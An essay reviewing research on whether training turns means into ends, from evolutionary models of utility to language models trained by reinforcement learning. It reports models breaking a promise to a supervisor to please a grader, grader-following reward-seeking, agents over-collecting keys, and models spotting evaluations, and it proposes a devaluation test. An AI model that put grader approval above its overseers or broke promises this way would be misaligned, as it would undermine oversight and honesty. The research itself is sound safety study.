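The agent is undecided when δ = −y, so the formula implies that accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average in those cases.

In one of their examples, the probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1 that contains no information.

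- With y = 0, the agent is undecided when its impression of q equals p. In those cases p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 and the agent eats too seldom.
- With y = 1/3, it is undecided when its impression of q is 1/3 higher than p. Then p lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as q, so no other value of y does better.

The agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't like food and about 52.5 per cent if it does. If it knew q, it would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time. Liking food therefore makes up for a little under half of the success it loses by not knowing q.

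The best liking for an action therefore corrects the agent's error in judging that action, rather than reflecting how important the action is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that selection need not favour a taste for courtship if the agent likes sex and knows what leads to it.

Also, only the errors the agent makes when it is nearly undecided matter. In another example, the agent's estimates of both options are right on average, yet the best y is negative. p is usually low but occasionally high, with an average of 1/4. The true q is also 1/4, and the agent's impression of it varies between 0 and 1/2. The agent can therefore be undecided only when p is below 1/2. This excludes all the best opportunities and leaves an average p of only about 0.18, so a mild dislike of the option helps. Conversely, an agent that misjudges many situations could still do best by wanting only descendants, provided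 that it is right on average when undecided.

Selection might instead have given animals better beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that small mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but can hardly give it knowledge of vitamin A. They put the chance that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth at about 2 per cent, and an animal that likes sex doesn't need to know this. Their reply is plausible, but they assume it in their model rather than prove it.

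### Temptation and fear

A fixed liking for food may be too crude, because an agent can judge some situations better than others. A hunter may have good evidence about the dangers of a particular trip but little idea whether skipping one meal is safe. Samuelson and Swinkels give another example, in which the best extra utility is 1/8 when the agent is relatively well informed and 3/8 when it is less well informed. Suppose the first case is a steak the agent would have to hunt for and the second is a steak on the table. If the pleasure of eating must be the same in both cases, selection can still produce the difference by adding a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten.

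They interpret the penalty as temptation. An agent built like this may reasonably avoid a steakhouse even if it is sure it would order the salad. So the best reward can depend on something that doesn't affect reproduction, in this case the sight of food the agent doesn't eat.

Some fears may have a similar explanation. An inborn fear is most useful against a danger that people would otherwise learn about too late. Suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The survivors learn to avoid it. Suppose also that the snakes in a swamp kill a visitor on one crossing in 1,000 and go unnoticed on the rest. One crossing is less dangerous than one mushroom, but someone who crosses 1,000 times gets no warning and has about a 63 per cent chance of dying.

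The same likes can become harmful when the conditions that favoured them change. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which made more sense when famine was more likely.

### Other economic explanations

Samuelson and Swinkels contrast their model with the one in Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). Robson's agents have to learn from experience which foods are best in their environment. If they valued only descendants, they would have very few results to learn from, because a person eats thousands of meals but has only a handful of children, years apart. An inborn liking for certain nutrients gives much more frequent feedback, as the chess program's reward for capturing queens was meant to do.

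*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a Simon Fraser University seminar abstract, divides the knowledge between evolution and the individual differently. Evolution has established that food is good for the individual, and the individual knows where the food is. If its inborn utility reflects the value of food, the individual can use what it knows about location to make the best possible choice. This closely matches the hypothesis that rewards reflect what environments have in common and learning deals with local details. It is also more optimistic than Samuelson and Swinkels' example, in which the liking only partly makes up for the agent's ignorance.

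Natural selection may have shaped people's predictions of reward as well as the rewards themselves. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that this error could be useful when enjoyment adjusts to past experience. For example, a person who expected today's gains to make tomorrow's less enjoyable might hold back today. Separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience reduces this problem.

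### Creatures that inherited their goals

Ackley and Littman (1991) let goals evolve in a simulation, which they described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their creatures moved around a grid with food, predators and places to hide. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each creature had two small neural networks:

- The *evaluation network* rated the creature's situation with a single number. The creature inherited this network, which stayed fixed for life.
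- The *action network* chose which way to move. The creature inherited its starting weights, and learning then changed them.

At each step, the creature compared its new rating with the previous one. A rise made its last action more likely in similar situations, and a fall made it less likely. Creatures with enough energy reproduced, passing on the weights they had inherited, with occasional mutations, but nothing they had learned. Creatures that ate and stayed alive left more offspring, without the experimenters scoring them.

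The inherited ratings worked rather like the potentials in potential-based shaping. Learning responded to changes in the rating, so a creature was rewarded for reaching food but not for then standing next to it.

Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, reports how long populations survived in 100 runs of each version. Populations that both evolved and learned did best, and those that only learned came close behind. Populations that only evolved did little better than those with fixed random networks, and both did worse than creatures that wandered at random. Ackley and Littman's explanation was that a good evaluation function is easier to produce than a good action function. It is simpler to specify a goal such as being near food than the movements that achieve it.

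They then kept one long-lived population running for millions of steps and measured how fast different genes changed. Mutations occurred in all genes equally often, so a gene that changed slowly was probably one the creatures needed. For the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating food changed least. After that, the genes for acting on food changed least and the evaluation genes varied more. By then, creatures approached food from birth, so they depended less on learning to do so from a goal. Biologists call this gradual shift from learned to inborn behaviour the *Baldwin effect*.

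A related effect, which Ackley and Littman called *shielding*, is a bigger problem for inferring goals from behaviour. A creature with good inborn behaviour can survive even if its evaluation network would teach it the wrong things, so selection doesn't weed out the bad network. Inherited goals can therefore deteriorate while behaviour still looks sensible. But the evidence for this genetic change comes from a single extended run, and Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

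Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The original paper left out the learning rates and many other details, so they chose these themselves. They also tried creatures that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. They ran each version 4,000 times and stopped every run after 2,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived.

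| Version | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | not tested |

Populations that wandered at random lasted 864 steps. With neural networks, learning again mattered more than evolution, and the combination did best. But populations with rule lists that only learned outlasted those with neural networks that both learned and evolved, so the creatures' design mattered more than whether their goals could evolve. The runs were far too short to test the later decline of inherited goals, which began only after hundreds of thousands of steps in the original experiment.

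### Is curiosity a different kind of reward?

Psychologists usually distinguish *extrinsic* motivation, which comes from a separate reward, from *intrinsic* motivation, which Ryan and Deci, quoted by Barto, define as doing something "because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Singh and colleagues argue that the two do not differ sharply in computational terms. Both kinds of reward are primary, and selection favoured both because they contributed to reproductive success. They differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to that success, which is a matter of degree. In Boxes, for example, eating scored a point immediately, while opening a box only made a point possible.

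This explains well why curiosity can be inborn without being mysterious. But it doesn't capture Ryan and Deci's distinction, which concerns a person's reason for acting. A child who paints for fun and a child who paints for a prize have different motives, however much painting helped their ancestors survive. Barto's examples of extrinsic rewards are prizes, high grades and well-paid jobs, most of which people have to learn to value. Such learned rewards have no obvious place on a scale of inborn ones.

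The scale also depends on what counts as fitness. In Boxes, eating contributes to fitness as directly as possible because the experimenters scored meals, but for a real animal, eating is a means to reproduction. Singh and colleagues' claim is therefore best read as an account of where rewards come from, and psychologists can still classify motives by what people experience.

### What can simulations show about real evolution?

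Simulations allow comparisons that biologists can't make in nature, such as between the same population with and without learning. They can show that a process is possible and which conditions it needs, but not, by themselves, that it happened. Mitchell repeats a similar warning from the biologist George Gaylord Simpson, who accepted that learned traits could become inborn but doubted it followed that this was common or important.

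A model's simplifications can also produce its result. In a 1987 simulation of the Baldwin effect, Hinton and Nowlan gave each individual 20 switches, some fixed by its genes and the rest set by guessing. Just one of about a million combinations was useful. The population improved only when individuals could guess. But genes and guesses set the same switches, so genes could directly encode whatever an individual learned. Mitchell gives this as one reason the effect was so strong. Real genes affect behaviour only through a long process of development.

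The reward experiments make a different simplification by passing only the reward from one lifetime to the next. Real animals also inherit reflexes, ways of learning and much else. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, similarly criticizes using ordinary neural networks to study the human mind. Researchers usually start them from random weights and set the learning rule by hand, which decides in advance how much is learned and how much is inborn.

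Grimmer proposes letting simulated selection adjust both the starting weights and the learning rule. In a simple model of childhood, every failed task carries a chance of death, so early mistakes count as well as final skill. A child with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of three trials has a 73 per cent chance of surviving them all. A child that starts at 50 per cent and is perfect afterwards has only a 50 per cent chance. The model therefore favours inborn help for beginners, as does scoring an agent over its whole lifetime.

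That help could take the form of a goal, a reflex or a faster way of learning. To find out when selection favours goals, an experimenter would have to let all three evolve together and vary how much the environment changes between generations. Ackley and Littman's creatures could inherit both goals and behaviour, and over time they relied more on the inherited behaviour.

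## Does training a model turn means into ends in the same way?

Training a neural network also changes its goals, if it has any, along with its knowledge and habits. The reward experiments suggest how it might acquire goals that nobody intended. A search that scored reward functions only by how many meals the agents ate ended up rewarding them for opening boxes. Perhaps training a model only to finish tasks similarly gives it the goal of getting passwords or passing tests for their own sake.

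The models in question are mostly large language models. They first learn to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then practise tasks by reinforcement learning. In this last stage a program called a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the terms of the optimal reward problem, the grader's score is the designer's reward, training is the reward search, and one task is a lifetime. The argument then runs as follows:

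1. Training favours whatever scores well across many tasks.
2. The model is a bounded agent, so it can't always work out which steps lead to a high score.
3. Something inside the model works like a reward or a goal.
4. Training changes that thing slowly, while the model reasons quickly within each task.
5. Some means help in many tasks.

Therefore, the model comes to value those means directly.

### What becomes more common during training

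*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* makes the first premise more exact with an equation from population genetics, the Price equation. Let T be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, and let s be 1 for an attempt that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't. Let ω be the weight that training gives an attempt, with an average of 1. As *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out, one step of training then changes T by the covariance of ω and s. For a trait that is either present or absent, this comes to

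change in T = T(1 − T)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average weight of attempts with the trait and ω₀ that of attempts without it. Suppose a model looks for a password at the start of 20 per cent of its attempts. If those attempts have an average weight of 1.2 and the others 0.95, the share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, to 24 per cent.

The equation doesn't depend on why the attempts did well. Looking for the password may have led to success, or only accompanied something else that did. In the paper's toy model, the reward for each action stayed the same while the experimenters changed which actions carried the trait. The reward rose in the same way each time, but the trait spread differently. So training favours whatever accompanies high scores, whether or not it is a useful means.

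The effect of training also depends on what the model already does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how common various behaviours were before and after reinforcement learning. Some changed a lot, and the best predictions combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. In that formula, the rise is proportional to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, so training has nothing to select when every attempt scores the same.

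Training can't reinforce a means that the model never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether agents learn to switch to another action after their own failures. With too few successful examples, the agents kept their existing tendencies. Above a threshold, they discovered the new action during training and generalised it. The study covers one kind of decision and one family of algorithms, but it suggests that training differs from exhaustive search, which could assign a reward to half-open boxes whether or not any agent had opened one.

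### Limited in what respect?

Every trained model can do only so much calculation per word and take in only so much text at once, but the argument also requires that such limits lead to mistakes a different goal would correct. The bird in the corridors gained nothing from a taste for novelty once it could plan eight steps ahead, and in Samuelson and Swinkels' model a liking for food helps only if it corrects a mistake the agent makes about food.

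If a model reads that a database is locked and that the password is in another file, it can easily work out that it needs the password, so valuing passwords for their own sake would add nothing. Valuing a means directly is more likely to help when its benefits are hard to trace, as with keeping careful notes during a long job. Writing the notes takes time now, and they help hours later in ways the model can't foresee.

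As models get better at planning, they should benefit from valuing fewer means as ends. But a model is usually weakest at the start of reinforcement learning, and a value that helped it then might still be there at the end.

### Is there a goal inside the model?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, is the best-known account of how a trained system might acquire its own goals. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans and rates them by an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser, and it may sometimes produce a model that is also an optimiser, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. The model's objective need not match the training score, as long as it leads to good scores on the training tasks.

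Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot does well. In a home with a potted plant, it might vacuum up the soil. They also argue that if training favours models that compute quickly, it will tend to favour objectives that are easy to pursue. A bounded agent benefits from a reward other than its designer's for a similar reason.

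But this account only describes what could happen if a model contains an objective, and Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a reason not to assume that it does. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how the algorithm changes the agent. The agent need not represent reward, let alone want it. In the earlier gradient example, the policy of the agent that learned to go left or right was a single number, u. A reward of 1 only raised u, and nothing in the agent resembled a goal.

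The objection is correct about the algorithm, so the theorem about optimal rewards doesn't apply directly to trained models. The theorem concerns the best reward in a set of candidates, but gradient training doesn't compare candidates. It makes small changes to the weights that would have raised the score, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best goal, or any goal.

Training could still affect a model's goals without searching over them. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a model as having several motivations that it may act on in a given situation. When an action earns a high reward, training strengthens both the skill and the motivation behind it, at the expense of the model's other motivations. For example, if a model looks for passwords partly because it is interested in them, and doing so earns a high reward, that interest grows along with the skill.

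This reply assumes that models have motivations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* defines a motivation as mostly a high-level feature of the network's internal activity that stays the same across environments and sits between the input and the choice of words. This definition doesn't require a model to feel desires, and it requires much less than a mesa-optimizer's explicit objective. It may still be enough for the argument, which only needs the interest in passwords to influence what the model does in many different tasks.

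*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models have no drives of their own. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. Language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen also argues that nobody could build a machine that computes a complete utility function for the real world, because there are far too many possible combinations of outcomes. On this view, the familiar scenario in which an AI system seeks power as a means to some fixed goal can't arise.

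The point about utility functions doesn't affect the argument, since a goal can be very incomplete. The best reward in Hungry-Thirsty had four numbers, and it still gave the agent a lasting reason to drink. The point about prompts is stronger, but a model could take its task from the user and still favour certain steps whatever the task. Heylighen also accepts that language models absorb human values from text. People value many means for their own sake, so a model might pick up some of these values before reinforcement learning begins.

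### A goal, a belief or a habit

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent's reward function stayed fixed for its lifetime, while its table changed at every step. Similarly, a language model's weights stay fixed during a task, while its reasoning starts afresh with each new task. Training should therefore put whatever recurs across tasks into the weights and leave details specific to one task, such as the location of today's password, to the model's reasoning.

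The analogy is weaker at the next step, because a model's weights hold everything that carries over between tasks, not just a reward function. Training could respond to the usefulness of passwords in at least three ways:

- The model could come to believe that passwords open locked files, and look for one when it needs to open a file.
- It could acquire a habit of searching certain folders at the start of every task.
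- It could come to value having passwords.

All of these lead to the same behaviour while most files are locked. RL² policies, after all, did better than Zheng and colleagues' learned reward. When a means recurs, we have good reason to expect a model to learn about it, but much weaker reason to expect the model to pursue it as an end.

Some training conditions should favour a value over a habit or a belief. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward did better than the inherited policies once the experimenters changed what the agents' actions did. If a model has to obtain passwords differently in every task, a fixed habit of searching won't help much. A belief still works, but the model has to reason from the task to the password each time. A value makes some of that reasoning unnecessary, so it should help most when the model has little time to think before acting. Nobody seems to have tested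 this in a language model.

### Does varied training favour general strategies?

The last premise is that some means help in many tasks. Passing a visible test, finding a missing file and checking one's work all seem to qualify. Discussions of AI risk usually give the examples of acquiring power and avoiding shutdown, because they help with almost any real-world goal. But training can reinforce them only if they raise scores on the training tasks, and a ten-minute task in a sealed test environment may offer no chance to do either.

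*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

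Suppose, for example, that a training run reinforces 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over ten environments. A strategy that works everywhere can appear in all 1,000, but a trick that works in only one environment can appear in at most 100. If the same 1,000 attempts were spread over a hundred environments, the trick could appear in at most 10 of them, and the general strategy could still appear in all of them.

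*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, which compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without any thought of it. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rare at first still becomes dominant by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The variety needed rises as the starting probability of this reasoning falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. If a tenfold drop in the starting probability requires, say, three times as much variety, a further tenfold drop requires about three times as much again.

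The same reasoning applies to any step that is useful in most environments, and it supports the hypothesis that rewards reflect what environments have in common. However, both works are about how common a trait becomes. If the trait is looking for passwords, a model that looks for them because it values them would count the same as one that looks for them because it expects to need them.

### Agents that collected too many keys

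*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of an agent that kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. In this experiment, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key, but earns nothing for picking up keys. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so keys were always scarce, while the test mazes had more keys than chests.

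In a training maze with, say, three keys and six chests, the agent can open three chests, so every key it picks up is worth a full reward. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys are worthless. The agents still collected keys they didn't need.

This looks like a means that has become an end. But it is an incomplete devaluation test, because the agents were no longer learning when the experimenters changed the mazes. Langosco's agents may have valued keys in themselves, or they may have been acting on old estimates they had no way to correct. The difference hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do tomorrow, but it matters a lot for predicting what it will do after it learns that the keys are useless.

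### Models that follow their grader

Language models can take in such news without further training, by reading it. They can also learn it by training on new documents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this kind of training to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this dependence *reward-seeking*.

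Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences above the users'. The documents needed to describe both preferences because, if they had described only the grader's, a model with the goal of pleasing users might have used the same style on the assumption that users liked it too.

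To check the method, they first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on only some of the tasks. When the documents opposed two authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

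In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by using that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

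This is fairly strong evidence against the view that models only adopt the goals people give them in prompts, but it doesn't show a means turning into an end. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both models that pursue the grader's approval as an end and models that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their weights. Both kinds would follow the grader in these tests.

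The experiment comes closer to a devaluation test for finishing the task, and the result goes against the argument. Finishing the task had presumably earned reward throughout training. If it had become an end for the late version, the model should have kept breaking promises in order to finish, even when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It did so in only 9 per cent of attempts, less often than the early version. The documents also changed what leadership wanted and may have drawn the model's attention to honesty in general, so the test isn't clean. Still, the late version seems to have treated finishing the task mostly as a means to approval.

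It is also odd to call the grader's approval a means. A model whose goal is approval has a goal nearly identical to the measure training uses to score it. The equivalent in evolution would be an animal whose goal was to have descendants. One would expect such a goal in an agent with few limits, since unbounded agents are conjectured to gain nothing from any other goal. Approval is a means only for the developers, who want good work and use the grader to measure it.

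Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is some evidence for the premise about inner goals, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But a belief about the grader, rather than a goal, could have the same effect.

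Reward-seeking does not always grow during reinforcement learning either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's run.

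### Could further training remove the value?

An agent in the original experiments could not unlearn its reward, but no part of a trained model is protected from further training in this way. If training can install a value, more training can presumably remove it, so it might be wrong to call the value an end at all.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows how much a protected part matters. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid, losing 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receiving 0.4 from a simulated caregiver whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. Walking five squares to the green one now loses the agent 0.225 and earns it nothing, so an ordinary agent soon stops going there.

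Another agent had a second neural network that had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, this network supplied the rewards, and the agent kept reaching the green square as often as before. It could also use these rewards to learn its way around grids with more obstacles. When the experimenters trained the second network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned reward from the network without reaching the square.

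A language model has no separate network that rewards it during training unless its developers add one. In that respect it resembles the agent that forgot its goal. But that agent forgot only because it kept learning after the reward stopped. Once developers stop training a model and release it, nothing updates its weights, so any value in them stays.

Even during training, a value disappears only if something selects against it or other changes to the weights happen to erode it. The objection that a more capable planner needs fewer built-in means is right that their benefit shrinks. When a model can work out for itself when it needs a password, attempts that also involve an interest in passwords do no better than others. In the Price equation, ω₁ then equals ω₀ and the change in T is zero, so the interest stops spreading, but selection doesn't remove it.

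If the interest lowers the model's reward, training will reduce it, though perhaps slowly. Suppose attempts without the useless search for a password have an average weight 0.2 higher than attempts with it. When half of all attempts include the search, one step of training lowers that share by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points. When 99 per cent include it, the share falls by only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.2 points, because training has so few attempts without the search to reinforce.

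*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a preference that did fade. An agent had to find cheese in a maze. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first drifted up and to the left, then learned to head straight for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. After more training, it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. Heading for the corner was a useful rule early in training, but further training replaced it with a more complex and more successful one.

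That agent lost reward in most episodes by heading for the corner, so there was steady pressure against doing so. A value that doesn't reduce reward in training and does harm only later would face no such pressure. Metoyer's agents suggest how that could happen, since they failed when they gained a reset action that the search had never included. Some values would be even harder to remove because the training reward itself contains them. As Marklund and colleagues showed, a reward function learned from people's choices can reward means directly, and further training then strengthens the value.

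### A devaluation test for a trained model

None of these experiments separates wanting a means from using it, but a different experiment could. An experimenter could train a language model on simulated office tasks in which many files are locked, scoring it only on the finished task. The passwords would be in different places each time and require different actions to get, so a fixed routine would not be enough.

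The experimenter would then move the model to tasks in which no file is locked, so that passwords no longer help it succeed. The model would have to know this, but if the instructions announced it, the model might take the announcement as a sign of a test. Højmark and colleagues found models doing this in some evaluations, which is one reason they used documents. Documents could likewise teach the model that the office has abolished passwords. Before going further, the experimenter would check that the model correctly predicts that a password won't help.

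The model would then face two situations with its weights frozen. In one, it could find a password by familiar means. In the other, it could get one only through an action that had never produced passwords during training, such as asking a colleague.

| Passwords are, for the model, | Familiar way to get one | Unfamiliar way to get one |
|---|---|---|
| a means | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| the object of a habit | Uses it | Ignores it |
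| an end | Uses it | Uses it |

The result would be more informative if the experimenter deducted 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the score for each useless password and recorded when the model stopped collecting them. A model that collects useless passwords when there is no penalty but stops when each one lowers its score by 1 per cent has, at most, a very weak preference for them.

The test would also need models for comparison. One would earn reward directly for passwords, to confirm that the test can detect when a model treats them as an end. Another would go through the same training without any locked files, because a model might have picked up an interest in passwords from human text. A model might also keep a password in case it proves useful later, so the experimenter should erase everything after each task and make sure the model knows this.

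To test the explanation as well as the result, the experimenter would vary the share of training tasks with locked files and how much the model may reason before it acts. If means become ends for the same reason as in the reward experiments, the models that keep collecting useless passwords should mainly be those trained with many locked files and little reasoning. If models allowed to reason at length collect them just as often, boundedness is not the explanation.

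Finally, the experimenter would resume training on unlocked files and let every model reason at length. Searching for a password would lower the score for half the models and leave it unchanged for the other half. If the interest faded equally fast in both halves, losing its benefit would be enough to remove it. If it faded only where searching lowered the score, a more capable model could keep a value it no longer needed.
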